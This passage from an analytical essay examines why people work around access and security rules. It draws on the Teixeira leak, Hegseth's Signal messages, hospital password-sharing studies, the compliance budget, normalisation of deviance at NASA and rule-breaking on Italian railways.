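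The investigators found that people in the unit knew about what the Air Force called Teixeira's "intelligence-seeking activities" and failed to take proper action. His supervisors therefore knew he was looking for intelligence, but Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that the investigators found no evidence they knew he was passing material to outsiders.

This is a partial excuse at best. Rules on reporting suspicious behaviour are useful mainly before anyone knows of a leak, because a supervisor who waits for proof of one is too late to prevent it. Teixeira could evidently search for material that his job did not require, so enforcing the need-to-know rule depended on someone objecting when he did.

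The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty in failing to stop the leaker, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023). Some were removed from their posts, including Col. Sean Riley, who commanded the wing, and others received administrative punishments. The Air Force gave the intelligence group's mission to other organisations.

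No CIA rule required the DevLAN unit to monitor its developers, whereas the airmen had a duty to act on what they saw and did not do so. The number of people punished suggests that the problem went beyond one careless supervisor, but some of the 15 may not have known about the searches, since a commander can lose his post for failings that he should have known about.

### Signal and the Secretary of Defense

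In each of these cases, someone more senior could have enforced the rule. Enforcement was much harder in March 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth broke one of his own department's rules.

US forces were about to strike the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. On the evening of 14 March the head of Central Command, which ran the operation, sent Hegseth's office the plan over a classified network. The email was marked secret and not for release to foreigners. At 11:44 the next morning Hegseth posted details of the plan from his personal phone to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. He listed the aircraft types and their launch and strike times. The first strikes began about two hours later.

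The chat had 19 members, including the editor of *The Atlantic*, whom the president's national security adviser had apparently added by mistake. The magazine published the story nine days after the strikes.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the Signal message matched the email in substance. Both contained the sentence "We are currently clean on OPSEC", meaning that operational security was intact.

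The most obvious charge against Hegseth, that he had revealed classified information, failed because he has the authority to decide what the department classifies. He told the inspector general in writing that he had chosen "non-specific general details" that were either unclassified or safe for him to declassify. Only the president can overrule the secretary's decision to declassify information.

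There was reason to doubt that Hegseth had followed the normal process. Department policy says that officials must mark information as declassified before they handle it as unclassified. A Central Command official said in April that, as far as the command knew, nobody had asked to declassify the details and they were still secret. The inspector general nevertheless accepted that the decision was Hegseth's to make, a defence that a Central Command officer who had posted the same message could not have used.

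A second rule, Instruction 8170.01, was harder to avoid. It prohibits staff from sending non-public department information through unapproved messaging services, however secure they seem, and from using personal devices for official business. It allows exceptions only when all three conditions are met: the need is an emergency or otherwise critical to a mission; official channels are unavailable, impractical or unreliable; and the use serves the government's missions.

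Hegseth would have had difficulty meeting the condition about official channels. He spent that day in a secure room at his residence, where he had several means of classified communication and an aide whose job was to connect him to other officials. The inspector general concluded that he had not complied with the instruction, regardless of whether the information was classified.

The instruction was unclear about exceptions. It allowed heads of the department's components to approve the use of unapproved apps but gave no procedure for doing so. A memo from October 2023 had set out a procedure that required final approval from the department's chief information security officer, so a secretary who wanted an exception would have needed a subordinate's permission. When the department reissued the instruction on 12 March 2025, three days before the strikes, it did not include this procedure.

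The investigation also depended on Hegseth's cooperation. He declined to be interviewed, and his office would not hand over the phone. It supplied a partial copy of the chat, but a setting that one participant had chosen had automatically deleted the messages about the strikes. The inspector general found that this breached federal law on keeping records. The department also refused to provide a fuller transcript it had received from the White House, so the investigators relied on the most complete version available to them, which came from a journalist who should not have been in the chat and was published in *The Atlantic*.

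The inspector general has no jurisdiction over the White House or the intelligence agencies, so the report did not determine whether the other officials in the chat had broken their own organisations' rules.

The report's only recommendation was for Central Command, which had sent the plan over the proper network. Its email had the correct classification at the top and bottom but did not mark each paragraph separately, which policy requires. The command showed that it already trained staff to do this, and the inspector general closed the matter.

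The inspector general made no recommendations about Signal because it saw Hegseth's message as one instance of a wider problem in the department. In a companion report, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) summarised seven of its earlier reports, published between 2021 and 2024, on staff using unapproved messaging apps, and recommended better training for senior officials.

This makes sense if officials do not know the rule, but it seems less likely to work on someone who does not accept that he broke it. Hegseth's spokesman called the findings a "TOTAL exoneration", but Defense One (2025) pointed out that they were not. DefenseScoop reported that few details of the Pentagon's follow-up were public when the two reports came out.

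The message may have been one of several lapses. News From The States reported that eight officials described several Signal groups that Hegseth had set up, in which he and others allegedly discussed official business. One official said Hegseth had posted the same attack plans in another group. Hegseth gave the investigators no information about that group, so that claim rests on the official's word.

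### Who knew, who benefited and who could have stopped it

In each of these cases, some people nearby could see the departure from good practice. DevLAN's users knew they were sharing passwords. NSA officials knew they had no reliable count of privileged users, and some of Teixeira's colleagues had noticed his searches. Everyone in the Signal chat could see the message about the strikes. The people who knew were usually not those who would have suffered from a leak, and they did not always know enough to see the danger. Teixeira's supervisors, for example, may have thought he was just too curious.

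The benefits differed more. The CIA unit worked faster, and probably more easily, because its developers faced few restrictions. The NSA could tell Congress it was making progress while many of its staff kept or regained access they found useful. Hegseth could brief his colleagues in one message, although he had secure ways to brief them. Teixeira's supervisors seem to have gained little beyond avoiding an awkward report about a colleague. In all four cases somebody saved time or trouble straight away, while the risk fell largely on other people, including the aircrews over Yemen.

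The cases differ most in who could have intervened. Any of the people who knew about Teixeira's searches could have reported him, much as one convoy crew at Barksdale ended the warhead incident by doing its check. The NSA's director or the congressional committees could have asked for the numbers behind the claimed reductions. At the CIA, the unit's managers could have tightened DevLAN's security, but nobody outside the unit had clear authority to make them do so.

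Hardly anyone except Hegseth himself could have stopped him. The two aides with him that day worked for him, and the inspector general could investigate only afterwards. Only the president could overrule him on classification, and the president's national security adviser had added the journalist to the chat.

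## Why do loyal staff work around access rules?

Few of the people in these cases wanted to harm their organisation. Apart from the thieves and leakers, most were officers who wanted some sleep, developers who wanted to get on with their code, and crews who wanted to finish loading an aircraft. Investigators questioned many of them afterwards, but people facing punishment have good reason to be careful about what they admit. Hospital staff and office workers have spoken more frankly to researchers.

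### Logging in on a hospital ward

*Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith and colleagues, 2015) draws on interviews with and observations of hundreds of medical workers. The researchers also questioned 19 technical people, such as security experts and chief information officers, shadowed clinicians, and collected reports from medical discussion lists.

Many of the workarounds they found involved passwords. Staff left them on sticky notes on medical devices and in medication rooms. Whole hospital units shared one password for a device and taped it to the device. Some emergency supply rooms had the code written on the locked door so that a clinician who forgot it wouldn't be stuck outside. One software vendor even handed out monitor stickers for users to write their username and password on.

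Other workarounds kept people logged in. Hospitals want a session to end when its user walks away, so nobody else can read or change records in that person's name. One hospital used sensors that detected whether anyone was near the computer, and staff covered them with Styrofoam cups. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. Clinicians also left their sessions open as a courtesy to the next person. The researcher Rosa Heckle saw them do this even during security training.

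These habits sometimes caused harm. Koppel found in an earlier study that physicians ordered drugs for the wrong patient because someone had left another patient's record open. In another case, a hospital technician used a physician's PIN to create fake reports.

The time lost to logging in helps explain why staff took the risk. One physician used a dictation system that logged him out after five minutes and took a minute to log back into. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in. That would be about 90 logins, or one every nine minutes, which is plausible with a five-minute limit, although he may have overestimated out of frustration.

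In some cases the system made the official procedure impossible to follow. One hospital required a doctor's thumbprint on every death certificate, but the scanner could recognise only one doctor's thumbs, so this doctor signed all the certificates, including those for other doctors' patients.

More often the official procedure was possible but slow. At one hospital, nurses had to record the minute a patient entered the operating room, a two-minute walk from their computer. On paper, they had written the current time plus two minutes. The electronic record did not accept future times, so the nurses stayed logged in, turned off the monitor, wheeled the patient down the hall and came back to enter the time. They could have logged out and back in, but turning off the monitor was quicker.

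Koppel and colleagues conclude that workarounds are the norm. Workarounds are probably widespread, since they saw them in many hospitals. But they give no rates, and discussion lists tend to attract the most striking stories.

### How many people borrow a password?

In *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (2017), Hassidim, Korach and colleagues tried to measure how common one workaround, sharing logins, is among medical staff. They thought people might feel too guilty to admit sharing their own login, so they asked whether anyone had ever shared one with them. Of 299 Hebrew-speaking medical staff who answered, 220 (73.6%) said yes. The 171 who estimated how many logins they had received gave an average of 4.75. All 45 residents (doctors training in a specialty) had received one, compared with 38 of the 66 nurses.

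The respondents were self-selected, which is a serious weakness. The researchers sent the survey to people they worked with and posted it in Facebook groups, and they estimate that about 2,500 people saw it in total. Only 12% of them answered. The true rate would be about 9% if none of the others had ever received a colleague's login, and about 97% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't show where in that range the true rate lies.

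The question also covered a person's whole career, so a senior doctor could have answered yes because of one night as an intern. Some respondents may also have received a password without using it, but Medical Xpress' *A majority of medical professionals improperly share log-in credentials to EMRs* (2017) reported that nearly three-quarters had used a colleague's password.

The reasons people gave are more informative than the headline rate. The survey asked why they had received someone else's login, and two of the answers varied greatly by occupation:

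| Group | Had no account of their own | Had an account with too few permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 77% | 56% |
| Interns | 83% | 69% |
| Nurses | 10% | 15% |

Hassidim and colleagues attribute the pattern to how hospitals organise work. Israeli medical students can change departments every week, but registering a new user is slow, so they start work before they have an account. When a hospital is short of staff, especially during on-call shifts, doctors hand administrative tasks to interns and students whose accounts don't permit those tasks.

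It is easier to set the right permissions for nurses than for doctors because regulations list what nurses may do. A nurse who meets an unexpected task outside that list can also pass it to a doctor, but the doctor on duty may have nobody to pass it to.

This explains well why interns borrow passwords, but it explains little about why nurses do. More than half the nurses had received a colleague's login, and few of them gave either reason in the table. Most presumably had another reason, perhaps that it was quicker.

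A second survey, this time in Canada, also found that the practice was common. *Understanding Cybersecurity Practices in Emergency Departments* (Stobert, Barrera and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 347 emergency staff, most of them doctors, out of at least 1,500 invited. Among those who answered, 53% said they had used a system under someone else's login. The paper says they did so "regularly", but the questionnaire asked only whether they ever did.

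Nine in ten of the Canadian staff had to log in to at least some systems more than once a shift, and 43% had to do so for every system. This fits the idea that repeated logins encourage people to borrow a session, but the figures don't show that the logins caused the borrowing.

People may admit to sharing logins much less often in face-to-face interviews than in anonymous surveys. In the hospital interviews reported in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most staff denied sharing logins, and the researchers never saw anyone do it, but five members of the support team said it happened. The support team could be wrong about their colleagues, but they had less reason to deny it, so the anonymous surveys are probably closer to the truth.

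These surveys date from 2014 and 2019, and badges may have replaced many passwords since. A third of the Canadian respondents already had a card they could tap on a reader. Hassidim and colleagues doubted that such devices would end the problem, because people can leave a card for a colleague just as they can share a password.

### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) suggested in *The Compliance Budget* that people have a limited tolerance for security work, which could explain why someone logs in properly in the morning but uses a colleague's session in the afternoon. They interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the benefits and drawbacks they saw in compliance, both for themselves and for the organisation.

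Beautement and colleagues compare this tolerance to a financial budget. Each security task uses up some of it, and people comply until the accumulated burden exceeds what they will bear, then look for a way round. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the same idea, lists the burdens people weigh, including physical and mental effort, delay, having to restart a task, and the risk of being less productive. How heavy the burden seems to the user matters more than how heavy it measures.

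For example, suppose a nurse has to log in 60 times a shift and each login takes 40 seconds, for a total of 40 minutes. If she is willing to lose only 30 minutes a shift to security, she reaches her limit after the 45th login and will be tempted to do the last 15 tasks on a session that a colleague has left open.

Suppose the hospital introduces a new form for the drug cabinet that takes her ten minutes a shift. That leaves 20 minutes of her budget for logging in, which is enough for 30 logins. She starts borrowing sessions earlier in the day, although the hospital hasn't changed anything about the logins. A security department that assessed each rule separately would probably miss this, because 40 seconds is reasonable for a login and ten minutes may be reasonable for better control of drugs. If each login took ten seconds instead, all 60 would take ten minutes, and she could fill in the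 form and still have ten minutes left.

People don't actually calculate like this, and nobody changes their behaviour exactly at the 45th login. Forty seconds also feels much longer when a patient is in pain than during a quiet hour.

The budget is also hard to test, because it can explain either outcome after the fact. If a nurse keeps logging in, she still had some budget left, and if she stops, it ran out. A proper test would have to estimate people's tolerance first and then predict when they will stop complying. The seventeen interviews suggest the idea, but they are too few to establish that a threshold exists or where it lies.

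The approach came from earlier work on passwords. Adams, Sasse and Lunt (1997), in *Making Passwords Secure and Usable*, used questionnaires and interviews to study how users saw their passwords. Many users had problems linked to how many passwords they had and how often they used them. How far they followed the rules depended on how sensitive they thought the information was, what they thought of the level of security, and whether the mechanism suited their work.

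In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) challenged the general view among security departments that most users are careless and unmotivated. They accepted that users undermine passwords, sometimes knowingly, but found that this often happened because of how the organisation had implemented security or because users knew too little about it.

These two causes need different remedies. An explanation may be enough for someone who doesn't realise that a file is sensitive, but it won't help someone whose tools make the rule unworkable. *How Strong are Passwords Used to Protect Personal Health Information* gives an example from clinical trials, where staff used file formats that allowed only one password per document. Even well-trained staff had to share a password if they needed to read the same document.

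### Shadow security

People who work around a rule may still care about what it protects. *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Twenty said that colleagues encouraged them to be careful, and one had a teammate who turned people's screens upside down if they left them unlocked.

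Many of these same people had trouble with the official rules:

- 53 said that security measures had blocked their main task, and 43 had responded with methods that the company did not prescribe. One had learned to ask outsiders to change a file's extension so that it would get through the company's filter.
- 47 said that following the rules slowed their work down.
- 38 had at times made their own arrangements because IT support or the process for setting up access was slow. Thirteen mentioned people using colleagues' accounts in the meantime. One new member of a team received his own access after about four months, when he was about to leave.
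- 37 wrote down passwords for accounts they rarely used, and then tried to protect the piece of paper.

Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the home-made protections that staff adopt when they work around the rules. One employee, who didn't have the encrypted memory stick he was supposed to use, moved a file to another computer on an ordinary stick and then deleted it from the stick. He admitted that this wasn't perfect but said it was quicker than following the policy. That he deleted the file suggests he cared at least somewhat about protecting it.

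Deleting a file usually just marks the space as free, so someone may still be able to recover the contents. Stobert and colleagues make this point about the Canadian emergency staff, who also deleted files. Three-quarters of them used a personal device, such as a phone, to help care for patients. To protect patients' privacy, 43% deleted images and 38% deleted messages, while only 22% used the hospital's secure connection. But 77% avoided sending anything that identified the patient, a sensible precaution that works even if the message leaks.

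The quality of shadow security therefore varies a lot, and the people who devise it often can't tell which parts work. An employee who deletes clients' names from a document before pasting it into an unapproved AI tool probably can't tell whether that is enough to protect them.

Staff in the multinational had little help telling good methods from bad. Fifty-seven said they made sense of security messages by talking to their manager or colleagues. Managers often decided who could see what, yet the three managers in the study had received no security training. Eight people felt the company had ignored the problems they reported. One of them had objected when the company gave a contractor a laptop that still held a director's files.

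The count of 13 people who mentioned borrowed accounts is a minimum, because the interviewers asked about experiences of security policies and did not press people to admit breaking rules. The participants were volunteers who had answered a company newsletter, and the head of information security had encouraged staff to take part. People with a grievance about security may have been especially keen to talk, so the sample may not represent all staff.

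Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, had already used interviews to sort the reasons for breaking rules into three groups. Some employees did not know the rule or the risk, some found compliance too burdensome, and some could not comply at all. Both papers draw on the same project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Attitudes, penalties and excuses

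The problem with interviews like these is that someone who has broken a rule would rather blame the rule than admit to being lazy. Kirlappos and colleagues noticed that most of the people they quote on burdensome security seemed to know their behaviour was insecure, and gave a reason that made it sound legitimate.

But an excuse can also be true. If the company took four months to set up an account, the new employee needed some other way to do his job. The excuse for the memory stick is weaker, since he could presumably have asked for an encrypted one. It would help to check such stories against independent records, such as the IT department's record of when it created an account.

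Much of the research on security policies focuses more on the individual, using questionnaires to explain compliance by attitudes, habits and fear of punishment. *Seeing the forest and the trees* (2017), a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones), found 105 different explanatory variables in 25 quantitative studies and sorted them into 17 categories. Researchers had often tested a variable only once.

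According to deterrence theory, the best-known theory in this group, people break rules less often when they expect punishment to be certain, severe and quick. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) found that sanctions affected deviant behaviour overall, but that the effect depended on the context of the study. A meta-analysis by Cram and colleagues from the same year found that certainty of detection and severity of punishment each had an effect between 0.30 and 0.50, which counts as medium.

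If these are correlations, as is usual in this field, squaring them shows that each factor accounts for between 9% and 25% of the variation in compliance. That is too much to ignore, but something else would explain at least three-quarters of the differences between people.

Studies disagree about which part of deterrence matters. *Do it OR ELSE !* reports that employees who expected severe sanctions were more inclined to follow the rules, but how certain they thought punishment was made no significant difference. In a 2014 study of private internet use at work, Cheng and colleagues found that certainty of detection mattered but severity did not.

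Ertan, Crossland and colleagues (2018) reviewed this literature for the UK Cabinet Office in *Everyday Cyber Security in Organisations*. They found mixed results for both rewards and sanctions, and called the evidence base "inconsistent and poor". They cite a finding that rewards often fail when people gain more from breaking the rule, which is much what one would expect if people weigh benefits and drawbacks as Beautement and colleagues describe.

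Habit complicates both explanations. *Continuance compliance of privacy policy of electronic medical records* uses a hospital survey to explain compliance through both motivation and habit. A nurse who has used open sessions for years may now do so without weighing it up. If so, a faster login or a harsher penalty might not change her behaviour straight away.

*Electronic medical records in low-resource settings* reports that health workers in Tanzania said insufficient training and inadequate accountability exposed sensitive data to misuse. An organisation with these problems may gain a lot from teaching its staff the rules, even if training does little for people who already know them.

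Another difficulty is that many of these studies measure what people intend to do rather than what they actually do. Someone filling in a questionnaire can sincerely intend to log in every time and still use a colleague's session when three patients need attention at once.

Asking about punishment and compliance on the same form can also exaggerate the link between them. People who want to look responsible will probably say both that the organisation punishes violations and that they would never commit one. The cause may also run the other way, with people who often break a rule coming to think detection is unlikely because nobody catches them. A survey taken at a single point in time can't distinguish this from deterrence.

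Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) urge researchers to examine the assumptions behind deterrence theory directly, which could show whether the theory applies to a particular security setting. For example, researchers could check whether staff know what the penalty is, because a sanction in a policy that nobody has read can't deter anyone.

The two kinds of explanation are largely compatible. The burden of complying can explain why the same person follows one rule and breaks another, while attitudes can explain why two people with the same job and computer behave differently. Ophoff and Renaud (2021), in *Revealing the Cyber Security Non-Compliance “Attribution Gulf”*, warn that it is easy to blame a person's flawed decision when their surroundings probably influenced it too.

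In hospitals, inconvenience seems to explain workarounds better than a lack of respect for privacy does. Students and interns are unlikely to respect privacy so much less than nurses do, but they clearly have more trouble getting an account. A trial that made logging in faster on some wards but not others would test this better than another questionnaire, especially if the researchers recorded what staff did instead of asking them.

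### Do people with security clearances behave the same way?

Nurses and office workers don't normally go to prison for sharing a password, but people who handle nuclear weapons or state secrets can face criminal charges. They also know that losing a clearance could end their career, and their employers screen them before giving them access. All this should make them more careful.

Some cases from weapons and intelligence organisations, such as the CIA developers' shared passwords and the rushed checks at Minot, still look much like the hospital ones. The Y-12 guards who grew tired of false alarms fit the compliance budget particularly well, because each check took about as much effort as before but they had to make far more of them.

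This explanation fits other cases badly. Pete Hegseth had secure ways to brief his colleagues readily available, so he could easily have followed the rule on messaging apps. It seems more likely that he didn't think the rule mattered much, or didn't expect anyone to enforce it against him.

Prosecution may also be less likely than it sounds. The missile officers who left the blast door open and Teixeira's superiors received administrative punishments or lost their posts. The flight from Minot led to action under military law, but few lapses are as serious as losing track of nuclear warheads. Someone who signs a log late or skips a routine check can reasonably expect a reprimand at worst.

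Hospital staff also face some criminal risk. Hassidim and colleagues note that passing on a login can be a felony, yet most of their respondents had received one. This suggests that a serious penalty does little to deter people who don't expect to face it. The evidence is weak, though, because the survey didn't ask whether people knew the law, and a doctor who shares a password to treat a patient has a better defence than most.

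Cleared staff probably tolerate more inconvenience than nurses, since they chose a job in which security is a large part of the work. But they also have many more security tasks. Whether they run out of patience sooner than nurses depends on both, and neither the hospital surveys nor the scandals provide a way to measure it.

Repeating the Israeli survey at a weapons plant would not show whether penalties stop people from sharing passwords. Employees there would have to trust that their answers were anonymous, because they could lose their clearance for admitting they had borrowed a password. If only 5% said yes, the penalties might have stopped people from sharing passwords, or only from admitting it.

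Severe penalties also deter people only if someone can identify the offender. A developer who borrowed a password on the CIA's unmonitored DevLAN network had little reason to fear even a harsh punishment, and every colleague who did the same made offenders harder to trace.

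## How does a violation become normal practice?

The burden of logging in can explain why a nurse borrows a colleague's session on a busy afternoon, but not how a whole ward comes to treat open sessions as normal, so that a new nurse picks up the shortcut in her first week. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, the US Army officer Scott Snook and the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen each tried to explain how violations become normal practice. All three mainly studied accidents, so their ideas need some adjustment before they apply to vaults or passwords.

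### The shuttle's seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA had known for years that the O-rings were eroding in flight. Its engineers added heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, and the shuttle kept returning safely. NASA therefore came to regard the erosion as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

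Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, and in *System Effects* she describes how engineers came to discount the warnings. Flights with little or no damage often followed flights with damage, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. When something happened outside the limits they had come to accept, the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Once erosion became frequent, they took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

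Nobody hid the erosion, but the senior officials who reviewed each launch relied on the project engineers' own analysis, so they tended to confirm the engineers' view that it was safe to fly. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. The schedule also mattered, because NASA needed to meet it to secure its yearly funding from Congress. NASA stopped flights for faults that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to thoroughly study a fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

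In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam struck it. Foam had come loose on earlier flights as well, and the programme manager told reporters, "We were comfortable with it." The official investigation found largely the same organisational causes as for Challenger. This isn't independent support for Vaughan's theory, since she worked on the investigation's staff. But it is hard to explain the repeated pattern by blaming individuals, because the managers responsible for the Challenger decisions had moved to other jobs or retired early.

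NASA's engineers had grown used to a fault in a machine, and NASA staff were convinced that they had followed all the rules. People now often use Vaughan's phrase, "normalization of deviance", in a slightly different sense, for a group that keeps breaking a rule and sees no harm come of it. The Y-12 guards who stopped checking alarms are close to her original case, because with each false alarm they came to expect another. A vault supervisor who finds only one signature in the log might count the containers the first time and find them all there, but by the tenth time he probably won't count them.

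### What a year without harm proves

Suppose that one violation in 10,000 causes harm, and that an employee commits one every working day, or 250 a year. The chance that all 250 pass without harm is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 250 times, or about 97.5%. The same calculation gives very different results for longer periods and larger groups:

| Who breaks the rule | Violations | Expected harmful events | Chance of no harm at all |
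|---|---|---|---|
| One person for a year | 250 | 0.025 | 97.5% |
| One person for ten years | 2,500 | 0.25 | 78% |
| One person for forty years | 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 500 people for a year | 125,000 | 12.5 | Less than 0.001% |

The employee will probably see nothing go wrong for years, and she has a more than one in three chance of retiring without causing any harm. But her employer should expect about 12 harmful events a year across all 500 people. Unless someone tells her about the others' accidents, her own experience will make the rule seem pointless.

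A clean year is also very weak evidence that the habit is safe. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of a clean year would be 99.98%, close to the 97.5% at the higher rate. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in January should be only about 51% confident in the lower one by December. Even if one violation in 84 caused harm, so that 500 employees with this habit caused nearly 1,500 harmful events in a year, about one in 20 of them would still have a clean year.

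NASA had the same problem with a much smaller sample. It had launched the shuttle 24 times without a failure before the Challenger disaster. If every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 38% chance of getting through all 24 safely.

### Practical drift

Snook explained how separate groups can move away from a rule without noticing what the others are doing. He studied a 1994 accident in which two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. He explained it partly by practical drift, which his publisher, Princeton University Press, describes as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, examines the same accident as a failure of control at several levels of the organisation.

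Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, draws on Snook and others to explain how practice starts to drift from written rules. People often write rules for the worst case, when different parts of an operation depend closely on one another. On most days the parts don't depend on each other so closely and there is time to recover from a mistake, so the full procedure looks excessive and staff shorten it. If the shorter version works, it becomes the new starting point, and the next departure again seems small.

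A vault has a two-person rule for the rare night when one of them is a thief. The night shift might start by letting one person go in while the other waits in the corridor. A year later, the second person might only sign the log. The day shift, which still sends two people in, would still take two signatures as proof that two people had been inside. This could continue for years without trouble, until a container went missing and someone used the log to decide who could have taken it.

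*Bending The Rules*, by Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, makes a similar point about the offshore oil and gas industry. A person who breaks a rule almost always assumes everyone else will do the right thing. A worker who doesn't electrically isolate a machine may come to no harm until a colleague switches it on by mistake.

### Pressure from cost and effort

Rasmussen's model explains why staff usually drop precautions more often than they add them, although drift could in principle go in either direction.

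Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as moving within three boundaries. The organisation fails financially if it crosses the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and crossing the third, the boundary of acceptable performance, may cause an accident. Staff constantly vary how they work and soon find methods that take less effort, while managers press for lower costs. Both pressures push work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. Safety campaigns push it back, but only while someone keeps them up.

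The third boundary is especially hard to see where several safeguards protect against the same danger. Neglecting one safeguard has no visible effect, and how dangerous that is depends on what people elsewhere have neglected. In Rasmussen's example, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, people in different parts of the business each made decisions to save money or time, and none could easily see how those decisions would combine.

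The four payload checks at Minot had the same weakness. If each crew independently skipped one check in ten, all four would skip it on one move in 10,000. If each skipped half its checks, all four would skip it on one move in 16. A crew that slid from the first rate to the second would probably notice nothing, because nearly every unchecked payload would match the plan. The crews also worked to the same schedule, so a rushed day was likely to affect all of them, and they would skip the check together more often than these figures.

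Rasmussen's evidence comes largely from accidents, so it can't show how often a safeguard survives the same pressure.

### How managers take part

Managers create much of the cost pressure in Rasmussen's model, and they also decide which violations to notice. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner, who published a study of an industrial plant in 1954, used the term "mock bureaucracy" for rules that neither managers nor workers intend to keep. According to Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, a podcast episode on Gouldner's book, both sides usually ignore such a rule because someone higher up imposed it and it means nothing to the people on site. Gouldner contrasted mock bureaucracy with "representative" bureaucracy, in which both sides support a rule, and "punishment-centered" bureaucracy, in which one side forces a rule on the other.

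If Blair is right about the Minuteman codes, the launch locks were close to a mock rule, since the defense secretary had imposed them and SAC saw them mainly as an obstacle.

Most managers never put a violation in writing. They set a deadline and don't ask how their staff met it. Catino collects several older explanations for this tolerance. Supervisors who work closely with a group may come to share its norms. Leniency can also be useful, because staff whose boss overlooks small violations may feel obliged to work harder in an emergency. A rule that nobody follows is still of some use to management, which can point to it after an accident.

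Gouldner expected both workers and managers to support safety rules, since workers don't want to get hurt and managers don't want production to stop. Access rules have less natural support because breaking them is less dangerous to the person who does it. Someone who signs a vault log for an entry he didn't see mostly puts strangers at risk, whereas a railway worker who ignores a safety rule risks his own life.

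Hudson and colleagues surveyed 182 operators and supervisors on the North Sea to find out what predicts rule-breaking. Four factors together accounted for 64% of the variation:

- expecting to have to bend the rules to get the work done;
- feeling experienced enough to do the job without following procedures closely;
- seeing opportunities for shortcuts;
- poor planning of the work.

Managers can do a lot about the planning, and probably about the expectation too. Close supervision and the threat of punishment were poor predictors, which fits poorly with Trang and Brendel's finding that sanctions have some effect overall. The 64% is probably too high because it seems to be based on self-reported attitudes and conduct, as in many of the deterrence studies.

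An offshore study that Hudson and colleagues describe also suggests that a clean record can be misleading. Of the workers who responded, 33.8% had not broken rules recently but would have had no great difficulty doing so. Only 22.5% had kept to the rules and disliked the idea of breaking them.

### Track workers and judges in Italy

Catino's research compares written rules with practice in two Italian organisations. He used laws and internal procedures, interviews with people who worked in each system or knew it well, and press and television coverage. He reconstructed events afterwards and did not watch the work.

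The rule in the railway case is in effect an access rule. Before a maintenance crew may go onto the track, the railway's head of operations at the site must telephone the traffic controller for permission. One of them dictates the message and the other repeats it. The head of operations then authorises the crew in writing.

Shortly before midnight on 30 August 2023, a crew at Brandizzo, near Turin, began work without that permission. An empty passenger train hit them at about 100 km/h and killed five workers. According to the investigation's early findings, the controller had refused permission in three phone calls over about twenty minutes, and the last call was still going on when the train arrived.

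The head of operations apparently wanted to save time by watching for trains and warning the crew to move. A video one of the victims filmed moments earlier captured the words "If I say train, go that way". Another train had just passed, and he may have thought it was the last one before the work could start. He therefore broke the rule deliberately and then seems to have made an honest mistake, a combination that Hudson and colleagues call the most dangerous.

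In the following days, workers sent hundreds of reports to prosecutors or unions, saying that they too had been sent onto the track without authorisation. Crews often had only two or three hours for a job, and finishing late could bring financial penalties. More than 70% of the network still used paper forms and dictated messages to authorise work.

Catino's second case is about promotions in the judiciary. Rules that Parliament introduced in 2006 require the judges' governing council to choose court presidents and chief prosecutors on merit. A six-person commission had to consider at least eight or nine reports and about 30 indicators for each applicant, and there were 1,050 applications between 2014 and 2018. The council went through the formal steps but often ignored the files. Four factions in the judges' professional association had already bargained over who would get each post. The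 arrangement became a public scandal in 2019.

Catino concludes that violations depend on how well a rule fits the work and whether the people who must apply it support it. Compliance is highest when both conditions are met, but he considers violations inevitable when the rule fits badly and people oppose it. In that case, punishing or replacing the offenders does little, since their successors face the same conflict between the rule and the job.

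The railway case supports this fairly well, but the judges are a weaker example. The commission received about five applications a week, a heavy but not impossible load for six people. Overwork might explain why its members stopped reading the files, but not why they chose by faction instead of going back to seniority, the main criterion before 2006. The factions gained power from the bargaining, so self-interest probably played a part. *Rule breaking in organizations* (2025), a review of research across the social sciences, criticises the literature for treating each kind of rule-breaking as having a single motive.

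"Inevitable" is also too strong a conclusion to draw from two cases, both of which Catino picked because people were breaking the rules. A better test would include railway crews who had equally tight deadlines but waited for permission. Catino calls his analysis provisional.

### The case for adapting rules

Many safety researchers think it is wrong to see practice as a decline from the rule, though all these explanations can make it look like one. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviewed research on workplace safety rules since 1986 and found two opposing views. In one, rules are fixed limits on what operators may do, and violations are bad behaviour that managers should suppress. In the other, operators are experts who build rules and adjust them to local conditions, and adapting them well is a large part of their competence.

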